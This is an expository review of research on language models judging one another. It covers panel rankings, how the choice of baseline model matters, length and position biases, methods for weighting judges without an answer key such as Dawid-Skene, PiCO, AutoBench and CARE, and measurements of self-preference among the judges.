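Spearman's correlation equals 1 for identical rankings. For nine models without ties, its only possible values near 0.92 are 0.900, 0.917 and 0.933, so the council's figure must be 0.917. One judge, DBRX Instruct, also scored 0.917 by itself. Zhao and colleagues therefore overstate the result slightly in the abstract of the conference version, where they call the council's rankings more consistent with human evaluations "than any individual LLM judge". With only nine models, a rough 95% interval around 0.917 runs from about 0.65 to 0.98.

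Agreement was much lower on single comparisons. Two randomly chosen people preferred the same response only 51.9% of the time, and a person agreed with the council's majority 54.2% of the time. Participants couldn't declare a tie, so random choices would have agreed 50% of the time.

Both results are possible because a weak preference can still be steady. If 60% of people preferred the same response in every comparison, two people chosen at random would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, which is close to the observed 51.9%. With that split, even a panel that always sided with the majority would agree with a random person only 60% of the time. To agree 54.2% of the time, it would have to side with the majority in about 71% of comparisons. The real splits must have varied, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that 54.2% should be judged against a ceiling of about 60%, not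 100%.

A ranking combines many of these weak preferences. If the human raters' pairs always included the baseline, as the council's did, each of the other eight models received about 168 ratings. If those ratings were also independent, a model that people truly prefer to the baseline 60% of the time would lose most of its ratings less than 1% of the time. Ratings of the same response are not independent, so the real risk is higher. Random disagreement still largely cancels out, as in Gao and colleagues' whole-dataset averages, but errors that most judges share do not.

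The participants in the human study read the same responses to the same dilemmas as the council did. This partly explains why the council's ranking matched theirs so much better than Chatbot Arena's general ranking, which had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human one. Zhao and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by picking out Chatbot Arena prompts related to emotional intelligence and having GPT-4o mini judge new responses to 100 of them. The correlation rose only to 0.52. They suggest that the council may agree so closely with people mainly because its task is narrow.

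Human agreement in this field can be higher. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support in conversation, had 15 people compare replies from humans and 16 models, and reports a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, of 0.673. If two verdicts are equally common, 51.9% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.04. Some of the difference may come from the responses. Twenty models writing to the same word limit will often give similar advice, and people choosing between similar responses will disagree even if they have the same taste.

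### How many judges are enough

Zhao and colleagues used the recorded verdicts to simulate smaller panels. They randomly drew 1 to 19 judges and 10 to 100 dilemmas, calculated the ranking, and repeated this 100 times for each combination. Adding judges or dilemmas made the ranking steadier and the models easier to separate, but the gains became small beyond about 9 judges and 50 dilemmas. With fewer than 20 or 30 dilemmas, adding dilemmas helped more than adding judges.

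These simulations may understate the value of a large panel. They drew judges with replacement, so a panel of 19 contained only about 12 different models on average. But all the votes came from the same 20 models, and a larger panel of them won't remove any mistakes they share.

Zhao and colleagues also tested three smaller panels chosen by hand. The table shows two of them beside the full council and its best-matching single judge.

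| Judges | Separability | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| DBRX Instruct alone | 50.5% | 0.917 |
| Smallest model from each organisation | 71% | 0.88 |
| Top four models on Chatbot Arena | 79% | 0.88 |
| All 20, votes pooled | 90.5% | 0.92 |

Separability nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the correlation with people barely changes. With nine models, two swaps between neighbours in the ranking are enough to account for the difference between 0.88 and 0.92. The larger panels were more precise, but this study can't show that they were more accurate.

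In another simulation, some judges voted at random. Larger panels were less affected by them, even when the proportion of random judges stayed the same. This is expected because random votes pull every win rate towards 50% without favouring any model. If a quarter of the judges vote randomly, a model with a 70% win rate falls to 65% and a model with 60% falls to 57.5%. The gap between them shrinks but their order stays the same, and a larger panel reduces the remaining noise.

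A shared bias is much more harmful. Suppose a quarter of the judges always choose the longer response. A verbose model that would have won 60% of its comparisons now wins 70%, while a brief model that would have won 70% wins only 52.5%. This reverses their order, and adding more judges in the same proportions would make the wrong order look more certain. Zhao and colleagues tested only random voters, so their result is evidence that the ranking is robust to careless judges, but not that it is robust to judges who share a preference.

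### The effect of the baseline model

Zhao and colleagues first used an older version of GPT-4 as the baseline. In a trial run on 5% of the data, the other models beat it so often that the best ones were hard to tell apart. The researchers attributed its losses to its short responses, which averaged 173 words. They switched to Qwen1.5-32B because it had ranked near the middle in the trial.

With that baseline, Qwen1.5-110B, a larger model from the same family, finished first, ahead of GPT-4o. At the time, GPT-4o was first on Chatbot Arena and Qwen1.5-110B was twentieth. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Qwen1.5-110B benefited from being compared with a related model, an advantage they call successor bias. One plausible explanation is that models from the same family write similarly, so judges see the larger model's response as an improved version of the baseline's and consistently choose it.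 When the other model has a different style, the choice would depend more on taste, and the votes would split.

There is some evidence against this. Qwen1.5-72B is from the same family as the baseline and is larger, yet it scored 48.7, slightly below the baseline. The human raters also ranked Qwen1.5-110B in their top three, but their study followed the council's method, so it could have had the same bias. A full run with a baseline from another family would have been a better test, but Zhao and colleagues say they could not afford to use several baselines.

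Later work has confirmed that the choice of baseline matters, and that a middling one was sensible. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, then worked out the ranking that would result from using each model as the only baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Using it produced a ranking that had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairs. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest of the 22, with a tau of 0.818.

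As the baseline, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When every model loses to the baseline on a prompt, the result gives little information about how those models compare with one another. The best and worst baselines differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in tau correlation with human rankings, depending on the judge. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18, so the choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

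Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts an evaluator needs. A prompt helps to distinguish two models only if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline, which happened in 45% to 61% of comparisons. At 61%, an evaluator needs about 1,012 prompts in all to reliably detect that one model wins 55% of the useful ones. Even a 65–35 advantage requires 110 prompts, slightly more than the council's 100 dilemmas. These figures assume a single judge, and although twenty judges provide more votes on each dilemma, they can't correct for dilemmas that happen to suit one model.

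*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges have circular preferences, which make rankings sensitive to the choice of baseline. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing all the models with each other instead of with a baseline. In the paper, doing this and then fitting Bradley-Terry scores gave rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. For a council of 20, this would require ten times as many comparisons.

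### A last place for short responses

Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with a score of 11.6, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, came fourth with 50.6. The newer model's responses averaged 115 words and the older one's 228. The bottom four models all averaged under 200 words. Average length accounted for 54.5% of the variation in the council's scores across all 20 models, but only 12.5% among the models that wrote more than 200 words.

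Zhao and colleagues treat the short responses as a failure to use the suggested length, but the prompt asked for "at most" 250 words, so a 115-word response followed the instructions. It may still have been worse advice, since 115 words leave less room for practical suggestions. The human raters also put the council's lowest-ranked models at the bottom, and they described the better response as concise only 15.9% of the time. The council's preference for longer responses may therefore be one that people share. Asking the same model for long and short versions of its advice would show how much of the penalty was due to length itself.

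### Whether a broad panel is fairer

Zhao and colleagues argue that some tasks are too subjective for one model to judge fairly. If reasonable people can prefer different responses, relying on a single judge makes that judge's taste the standard, and the judge may also favour its own writing. Letting every model write questions, respond and vote gives each equal influence, and disagreement among the judges can count as a range of legitimate views instead of error.

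The council did limit the influence of any one model. Its ranking stayed much the same when Zhao and colleagues removed the judges' votes on their own responses. Using a council also meant they didn't have to choose a single judge. DBRX Instruct matched the human ranking as well as the council did, but it came tenth as a respondent and had below-average separability, so they would have had no reason to choose it in advance. They also couldn't have chosen judges by their performance on the task, because the models' scores had almost no correlation with their separability as judges (−0.04).

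The evidence that a broad panel represents people's tastes better than a single model does is weak. GPT-4o alone agreed with a random person 51.4% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the council's majority. Each figure has a sampling error of at least 1.4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be noise. GPT-4o agreed with the council's majority far more often (78.6%) than with people, but much of that gap arises because people were split almost evenly.

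Giving each model an equal vote also doesn't give each point of view equal weight, since OpenAI had four models on the council and Databricks had one. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 of the judges' explanations by the reasons they gave, "more actionable" was the most common reason, and "more gentle" and "more soft" were the rarest. Some of this apparent consensus may come from the prompt, which was the same for all the judges and suggested that they consider authenticity, clarity, empathy, actionability and verbosity.

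Even a perfectly representative panel would obscure legitimate disagreement if it produced only one ranking. If six in ten people want practical advice and four in ten want sympathy, a ranking by total votes puts the models that give practical advice first, even though the minority's votes are counted. To treat disagreement as legitimate, an evaluator would need to report how the votes split or give separate rankings for different tastes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that including every model doesn't guarantee fairness, though they are referring to the bias from the baseline.

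Later systems still have models judge one another but have moved away from this task. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) applies the approach to more models and many kinds of question, and Gao and colleagues replaced the baseline with complete rankings. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eight models evaluate each other over several rounds in mathematics and programming, where correct answers exist. They report 70.7% consistency in which models ranked highest, and found that OpenAI's models gave higher scores to OpenAI models. None of these studies repeats the council's experiment on emotional intelligence with newer models and a different baseline, so it is still unclear whether Qwen1.5-110B won because of the quality of its advice.

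## Weighting judges by their agreement with the panel

The 20-model council gave every judge an equal vote, although some judges were much better than others at telling responses apart. An obvious improvement is to give better judges more weight. An evaluator with an answer key could identify them by counting each judge's mistakes. When there is no key, several methods use agreement instead, giving a judge more weight when the rest of the panel supports its verdicts or its own answers. This can work well if judges make mistakes independently, but if several share a bias, it can reduce the weight of a judge that is right.

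### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The oldest of these methods comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. With language models as the observers, each response has a true label that nobody sees, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Each judge $w$ has a table of error rates, in which $e^w[k,c]$ is the probability that it gives verdict $k$ when the true label is $c$. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation of a program that implements the method, describes two alternating steps:

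1. Estimate the labels from the current error rates. If $p_c$ is the overall frequency of label $c$ and $y_j^w$ is judge $w$'s verdict on response $j$, the probability that response $j$ has label $c$ is proportional to $p_c \prod_w e^w[y_j^w, c]$.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates again, by comparing its verdicts with the label probabilities from the first step.

The program repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing much. The first step multiplies the judges' probabilities together, which is only right if the judges are independent given the true label. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states this assumption when applying the method to language models. The judges may all be right because the answer is obvious, but they must not be wrong together more often than they would be by chance.

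Under this assumption, agreement reveals accuracy. Suppose there are two equally common verdicts and judge $i$ is right with probability $a_i$. If judges $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $g_{ij}$ of the responses, then

$$2g_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Three judges give three such equations, which are enough to find the three accuracies if the evaluator also assumes that the judges are right more often than wrong. If the first and second judges agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% respectively. Without that assumption, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well.

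### PiCO and the idea that good writers judge well

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the judges' verdicts. When the judges also write the responses, an evaluator can use the quality of those responses as a clue to how well they judge. *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes a system built on this idea. All the models answer the same questions. The system then pairs up answers to the same question, removes the models' names, and sends each pair to randomly chosen models for review. An earlier version of the paper (Ning and colleagues, 2024) used five reviewers for each pair and allowed a model to review its own answer.

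A reviewer names the better answer or calls a tie. Each reviewer $s$ has a weight $w_s$ between 0 and 1, and every win that it awards adds $w_s$ to the winner's score. The score of model $j$ is therefore

$$G_j = \sum_{s} w_s \times (\text{number of wins that reviewer } s \text{ gives to model } j)$$

The system starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the scores and the weights agree as closely as possible:

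$$\max_{w} \; \text{corr}(G, w)$$

Here corr is the Pearson correlation. Ning and colleagues call the idea behind this the consistency assumption: stronger models write better answers and also judge more accurately, so a model's weight should match its score. The system also repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring reviewer and optimises again, until 60% of the reviewers are gone. With 15 models, six remain as judges.

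The calculation uses no human ranking, but a high correlation between scores and weights isn't evidence that the resulting ranking is right. Each score is a weighted sum of votes. If every reviewer gives every model at least one win, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices, guarantees that some set of weights will produce scores exactly proportional to those weights. Unless all the scores are equal, the correlation between the two is then 1, even if the reviewers are poor.

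Ning and colleagues therefore compared PiCO's ranking with human rankings on three sets of questions. Their 15 models dated from 2022 and 2023 and ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo to weak open models such as Dolly-12B. The table gives the Spearman correlations. PRE is an earlier method that weights reviewers by their scores on an exam graded against human judgments.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
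|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| All votes counted equally | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3 as the only judge | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| PRE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| PiCO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

PiCO matched or beat PRE without human labels. It also did about as well as Claude 3, a much stronger judge than any of its reviewers, which is useful to an evaluator who has only weak models. Rankings by accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, which have answer keys, correlated with the human ranking at only 0.53 and 0.32. As in Gao and colleagues' study, though, the standard was human preference, not correctness.

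In the earlier version of the paper, a single reviewer put an average of 38.8 of the 105 possible pairs of fifteen models in the wrong order on Chatbot Arena. Counting all the reviewers equally reduced this to 24. Learned weights reduced it to 18, apparently with all the reviewers still in place, and the full system, which removes the weak ones, reached 12. Pooling the votes therefore helped most, and removing weak reviewers seems to have helped as much as weighting the reviewers.

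Ning and colleagues also tested the consistency assumption directly by setting the weights from the human ranking, from 1 for the best model down to 0 for the worst. This raised the correlation by 0.01 to 0.02 over equal weights, while reversing the weights lowered it by 0.04 to 0.08. Better writers did tend to be better judges, but weighting judges by the true order of the writers helped little. PiCO gained much more over equal weights, 0.07 to 0.16, perhaps because a few good reviewers decide its ranking.

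The test also favored the assumption, because some of these models could barely follow instructions, and a model that can't do that will both write and judge badly. In the 20-model council, whose members were closer in ability, a model's score for its advice had almost no correlation with how sharply its judgments separated the other models.

PiCO also reports that its learned weights reduce self-preference. ChatGLM-6B and MPT-7B often preferred their own answers, and PiCO gave both low weights. But the measure of bias after weighting multiplies each model's win rates by its weight, so lower weights shrink it even if the reviewers are just as biased. The weights can still limit how much a biased reviewer affects the ranking.

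### AutoBench, where models also write the questions

PiCO still needs a set of questions, and a model may have seen published ones in training. *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) tests a system, originally developed by the company eZecute, in which the models write new questions. In each round, a randomly chosen model writes a task on one of ten topics, such as logic, history or creative writing. All the models rate the task, and the system discards it if the ratings are too low. Otherwise, every model answers the task and scores every answer, including its own.

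If judge $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives model $j$'s answer the score $J_{ij}$, the answer's combined score is

$$r_j = \sum_i w_i J_{ij}$$

The system keeps a running average $c_j$ of these scores over all rounds so far. The weights for the next round are each model's share of the total:

$$w_j = \frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k}$$

A model's weight in this formula depends only on how highly the panel scores its answers, although Loi and colleagues write that the procedure "amplifies the influence of consistently reliable evaluators". A model that judges at random could keep a high weight by writing good answers, and a model can raise its own weight a little by giving itself high scores. The differences in weight are also small. If the models' average scores run from 3 to 4.5, the highest-scoring model has only 1.5 times the weight of the lowest.

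The test used twelve open models and 40 rounds. The final ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the models' ranking on MMLU-Pro and 0.63 with their ranking on GPQA, two sets of hard questions. Because both have answer keys, they are better standards than human preference for checking whether a panel rewards correct answers. When one model, gpt-oss-20b, did all the judging, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.59. But with twelve models, a rough 95% interval around 0.78 runs from 0.37 to 0.94, so the panel's advantage over a single judge is uncertain. The comparison also can't show whether the weights helped, because it changed the number of judges and not how they were weighted.

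The weights settled quickly, and Loi and colleagues interpret this as movement towards a consensus. But a running average would settle anyway, because each new round counts for less than the one before. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that the system could become an "echo chamber" in which models reinforce one another's weaknesses.

*UPME* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that can read images. A reviewer writes a question about a picture and compares two models' answers, and a separate program checks how well each answer fits the picture. With six models, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.944 with results on one human-annotated set of questions and 0.814 on another. Peer review without these additions had correlations of 0.725 and 0.463.

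### How a correct judge loses its influence

An invented example shows how the echo chamber can arise. Three judges, A, B and C, compare ten pairs of responses, each with one long and one short response. The longer response is better in six pairs and the shorter one in four. A and B always choose the longer response, and C always chooses the better one. The judges therefore agree on six pairs, and A and B outvote C on the other four. A and B are right 60% of the time.

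An evaluator who doesn't know this runs a simple version of Dawid and Skene's method, with a single accuracy for each judge, and starts all three at 70%. For a unanimous pair, the probability that the judges are right is 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%. For a disputed pair, the probability that A and B are right is 70%. The evaluator then uses these probabilities to estimate how often each judge was right. The estimate is (6 × 0.93 + 4 × 0.70)/10, or 84%, for A and B, and (6 × 0.93 + 4 × 0.30)/10, or 68%, for C.

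This version in effect weights each vote by $\ln(a/(1-a))$, where $a$ is the judge's estimated accuracy. The table shows the estimates over two rounds.

| | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C | C's share of the total weight | Probability that A and B are right when C disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 33% | 70% |
| After round 1 | 84% | 68% | 18% | 93% |
| After round 2 | 96% | 62% | 7% | 99.7% |
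| True value | 60% | 100% | – | 0% |

If the rounds continue, the estimates approach 100% for A and B and 60% for C, which is the reverse of the truth. A better starting point only delays this. Even estimates that start almost correct, at 60% for A and B and 99% for C, drift to the same result.

The independence assumption causes the error. Two independent judges who were each right 60% of the time would agree on only 52% of pairs, but A and B agree on all of them. The method cannot represent a shared preference for longer answers, so it best fits their agreement by estimating that both are always right. Checking the four disputed pairs against an answer key would show that C was right each time.

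Suppose A and B write long answers and C writes short ones that are better. A and B give each long answer 5 and each short one 3, and C does the reverse. Under AutoBench's rule, C's share of the weight falls from 33% to 30% after one round and 29% after two, and then stays there. A and B already outvoted C, so this small loss has little effect, but the weighting doesn't correct the ranking. PiCO would penalize C more, giving it the lowest score and removing it first.

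Real judges overlap less than A and B, but Dawid and Skene's method can still fail with them. In a test of nine judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the method was right on 70.7% of one set of questions, while a simple majority was right on 72.0%.

Some evaluators also use agreement to decide which judges to keep. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for small local models that could judge a dental hygiene tutor. They kept a judge if its scores matched those of two commercial models about as well as the two matched each other. One of the commercial judges reported finding invented facts in responses where no other judge did, and the paper lists this among the problems the screening exposed. That judge may have been mistaken or may have been the only one to notice a real error. DeShong and colleagues warn that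 judges can agree because they share a bias, and no dental expert has yet graded the responses.

### Separating quality from a shared taste

One way to address this problem is to model the judges' shared taste. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine learning conference ICML) assumes that several hidden factors influence the judges' scores. One is the quality of the response. The others, called confounders, are features such as length or style that affect several judges at once.

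The method starts from the precision matrix of the scores, which is the inverse of their covariance matrix. An entry of zero in it means that two judges have no direct connection once the other judges' scores are taken into account. CARE splits the matrix into two parts:

$$\Theta = S - L$$

$S$ is mostly zeros and records direct connections between particular judges. $L$ has a simple structure and records what many judges share because of a few hidden factors. One version, CARE-SVD, takes the strongest pattern in $L$ as quality and weights each judge by how closely it follows that pattern. The other, CARE-Tensor, is for cases where quality is either yes or no. It divides the judges into three groups that should be independent of each other once quality and the confounder are known, then recovers the hidden factors from how all three groups' scores vary together.

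Zhao, Shin and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six datasets where people had given numerical scores. The paper's headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote, a crude way to combine numbers. Compared with the best competing method on each dataset, CARE-SVD reduced error by about 3% to 25%.

One of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate method on five of six sets of yes-or-no labels and preferences. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six. Its largest gain was in comparing summaries, where it was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best older method. CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three of the six. So did Dawid and Skene's method, which was about 15 percentage points behind on two of them. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the better version of CARE matched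 people only 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

In another experiment, the judges saw a reference answer next to a response that contained no answer, only an opening such as "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted that response as correct 67% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. When the response was the single word "Solution", the majority accepted it 56% of the time and CARE-Tensor 37%. CARE can therefore remove some, but far from all, of the errors that judges share even when they have a reference answer.

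CARE can find several factors, but it has to identify which one is quality. Other researchers have proved that judges' outputs alone can't separate a right consensus from a wrong one, so CARE needs a further assumption. CARE-SVD assumes that quality causes the strongest variation shared across the judges and that confounders are weaker or affect only a few judges. Its proofs also assume that the hidden factors are unrelated, differ in strength, and influence the judges in patterns that don't overlap much. CARE-Tensor needs three suitably independent groups of judges, which may be hard to find if most of the panel was trained on similar data.

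The main assumption held up on the sets with human scores, where the strongest factor predicted those scores better than any other factor, although two of the six sets had no usable second factor for comparison. Zhao, Shin and colleagues also added two artificial judges, one of which scored responses by length, to a panel of ten models and two people. CARE assigned the length judge to a separate factor, along with one small model that seemed to favour length, and kept the human judges on the quality factor. This is convincing evidence that CARE can separate out a preference shared by two judges out of 14. In the three-judge example, however, two judges favour length, so length would be the strongest shared pattern and CARE-SVD would probably treat it as quality.

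In a simulation in the paper, CARE-SVD and the simpler methods fell towards chance when a confounder dominated the judges' scores. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct grouping of the judges and used a small labelled sample to identify the quality factor.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for real panels: have people rate a small set of responses, and choose the factor that best matches those ratings. They also set aside 15% of each dataset to tune CARE's settings against known scores or labels. The reported gains therefore come from a method tuned using some of the right answers, even though CARE doesn't use them when it combines the scores.

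## Blind judging by twelve models and the biases that remain

Weighting judges by agreement can strengthen a bias that several of them share, so it is better to prevent bias in the verdicts themselves. The usual precautions are to hide the models' names, shuffle the responses and ignore each model's vote for itself. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) tested these precautions by having one panel score the same answers under different conditions. Its results and those of several later studies show that much bias remains even when all three are used.

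### How the models tested one another

The panel consisted of 12 models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large. Each wrote 35 questions about facts, logic, current events, creative writing or practical tasks, 420 in total. Every model answered every question in at most 200 words, and received web search results only for current events. Then every model scored all 12 answers to each question, including its own, from 1 to 10. The judges had no web access and were instructed to put correctness first, ignore writing style and not guess who had written an answer.

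The judges repeated the scoring under three conditions:

1. names hidden and order shuffled
2. names hidden and order fixed
3. names visible and order shuffled

The ranking comes from the condition with hidden names and shuffled order. If $s_{ijq}$ is the score that judge $i$ gives model $j$'s answer to question $q$ in that condition, the peer score of model $j$ is the average over the 420 questions and the 11 other judges:

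$$P_j = \frac{1}{420 \times 11} \sum_{q} \sum_{i \neq j} s_{ijq}$$

Let $S_j$ be the average score that model $j$ gives its own answers in the same condition. Let $P_j^{\text{named}}$ and $P_j^{\text{fixed}}$ be its peer scores with visible names and with a fixed order. The bias measures are then

$$\text{self effect} = S_j - P_j$$

$$\text{identity effect} = P_j^{\text{named}} - P_j$$

$$\text{position effect} = P_j^{\text{fixed}} - P_j$$

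Most of the models had a positive self effect, though for several it was near zero or negative. Showing the models' names to the judges raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

The self effect depends on how strict the judge is as well as on self-preference. A judge that gives every answer one point more than the other judges has a self effect of +1, even though it favours no model. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge this and use the self effect to describe the gap in scores, not to explain it.

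### The check against labelled answers

Margalit and colleagues also ran the procedure on questions with known answers. They used 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and 611 of the harder mathematics problems in GSM8K. Across the 12 models, peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on GSM8K. Like AutoBench's test, this one compared peer scores with correctness rather than preference.

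On TruthfulQA, the scores that models gave themselves had a correlation of only 0.538 with accuracy. That supports leaving self-votes out, but the comparison with peer scores is uneven. Each self-score comes from a different judge, so differences in the judges' strictness affect self-scores fully. Any two models' peer scores share ten of their eleven judges, so most of those differences cancel. A fairer test would compare self-scores with the scores from one outside judge. With only 12 models, the correlations are also uncertain, with rough 95% intervals of 0.69 to 0.97 for peer scores and −0.05 to 0.85 for self-scores.

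A correct ranking of models doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right. Suppose judges give correct answers 8 on average and wrong answers 7, with a standard deviation of 2. One judge scoring a correct and a wrong answer would put the correct one higher only about 64% of the time. If one model got 80% of the 264 questions right and another got 60% right, their expected average scores would be 7.8 and 7.6. With 11 independent judges, each average would come from 2,904 scores, and the panel would almost never put the two models in the wrong order. Even if all 11 judges made identical errors on every answer, the order would be right about 87% of the time.

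If every model repeats the same misconception and every judge accepts it, all 12 models gain the same undeserved points and the ranking doesn't change. The correlation with accuracy can therefore stay high even though the whole panel is wrong about that question.

The labelled questions are also weak evidence about open-ended ones, where the judges can't work out or remember a single correct answer. As a smaller check, one of the researchers rated answers to 50 of the panel's own 420 questions. For the 540 answers that could be matched with peer scores, the correlation between the researcher's ratings and those scores was 0.520. It is lower partly because it compares single answers instead of model averages and relies on one person's ratings. Those ratings also covered a narrow range, with about 90% of the answers the researcher could assess getting at least 7 out of 10. Of the 57 weaker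 answers, 34 had wrong or incomplete information about current events, which judges without web access had little means of checking.

### What the models chose to ask

The same researcher reviewed all 420 questions and found 346 distinct tasks. Six models wrote the same puzzle about five machines making five widgets, and five asked for the capital of Australia. Repetition was most common in logic (38% of questions) and rare in creative writing (2%). It gives well-known puzzles extra weight in the ranking, though it doesn't directly favour any one model, since all of them answer the same questions. It also makes the confidence intervals too narrow, because their calculation assumes every question is new.

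On average, the models' peer scores were only 0.04 points higher on questions they had written themselves, although Gemini 3 Pro's were 0.41 points higher and Grok 4.1 Fast's were 0.47 points lower.

### Position and severity

When the order was fixed, the model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was shuffled. The largest loss in a later slot was 0.16 points. Both conditions used the same answers, so their quality can't explain the gain. But each model kept one slot throughout the fixed order, so the experiment can't show whether another model would have gained as much from going first.

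Position bias can be much larger when judges compare two responses. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models compare every pair of responses in both orders. The judges named a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. If a judge chose a given response with probability $p$ regardless of order, its two verdicts would differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half, so random indecision can't explain these rates and position must have influenced the verdicts.

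The strength and direction of this bias vary from judge to judge. Norman and colleagues found that one position's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' panel mostly chose the response they saw first, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite in *BayesJudge* (2026). Among 908 pairs of summaries on which its verdict did not follow the content, it chose the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the summary shown first in both orders once.

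Shuffling the answers removes position bias from rankings of models, because each model occupies each position about equally often, but it doesn't make a single verdict more reliable. Dropping self-votes has no effect on position bias, and adding judges reduces it only if they see the answers in different orders or favor opposite positions.

Some of the 12 judges also gave markedly lower scores overall than others. Models with higher peer scores tended to be stricter judges, with a correlation of −0.685 between a model's peer score and the average score it gave the others. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the average a strong model gives excludes its own good answers.

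Dropping self-votes gives severe judges an advantage. A judge that gives one point less than its colleagues lowers every competitor's peer score by 1/11 of a point, or 0.09, but doesn't lower its own. The evaluator can correct for this by rescaling each judge's scores to the same mean and spread, or by using ranks. Here, rescaling moved no model by more than two places and left the top five unchanged.

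### Biases that raise agreement and biases that lower it

The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.609, but a shared bias can produce agreement as well as quality can. A simple model shows how. Treat each score as the sum of the response's quality, a bias that all judges share, and a part peculiar to one judge, which includes random noise. If these are unrelated to one another and have variances $Q$, $C$ and $B$, the correlation between two judges is

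$$r_{\text{judges}} = \frac{Q + C}{Q + C + B}$$

A bias peculiar to one judge adds to $B$ and lowers agreement. A bias that all judges share adds to $C$ and raises agreement, exactly as a real difference in quality would. The mean score from $m$ judges has a correlation with quality of

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \sqrt{\frac{Q}{Q + C + B/m}}$$

Adding judges shrinks the individual part, $B/m$, but doesn't change the shared part, $C$. The table starts from $Q = 1$, $B = 1$ and no shared bias, then adds one unit of either individual or shared bias.

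| | Correlation between two judges | One judge's correlation with quality | Ten judges' correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Extra individual bias | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Extra shared bias | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Both kinds of bias make a single judge's verdicts worse by the same amount. With ten judges, however, the panel with higher agreement is much worse, so an evaluator who used agreement to choose between the panels would pick the wrong one.

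A shared bias may lower agreement, however, when it runs against quality. If all the judges like long answers and the long answers are worse, the effects of length and quality on their choices partly cancel.

Position bias can raise or lower agreement, depending on how the responses are ordered. If every judge prefers the first response, showing them all the same order raises agreement, while giving each judge a different order lowers it because the preference favors different responses. Shuffling can therefore make the ranking fairer even though it lowers agreement.

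### Self-preference when the names are hidden

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that judges can favour their own answers even when the names are hidden. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with names hidden and the order shuffled. The researchers measured self-preference by taking the average rank the seven other judges gave an answer and subtracting the rank its own author gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't appear to favour itself just because it writes well. Using ranks also removes differences in how severely the models judge.

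All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. On 200 of the questions, the average fell slightly when the judges saw the models' names, from 1.24 to 1.15, so the judges must be responding to something in the text. They may recognise their own style, or they may apply the same standards when judging as when writing. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so in some cases a model's own answer may also have deserved the higher rank.

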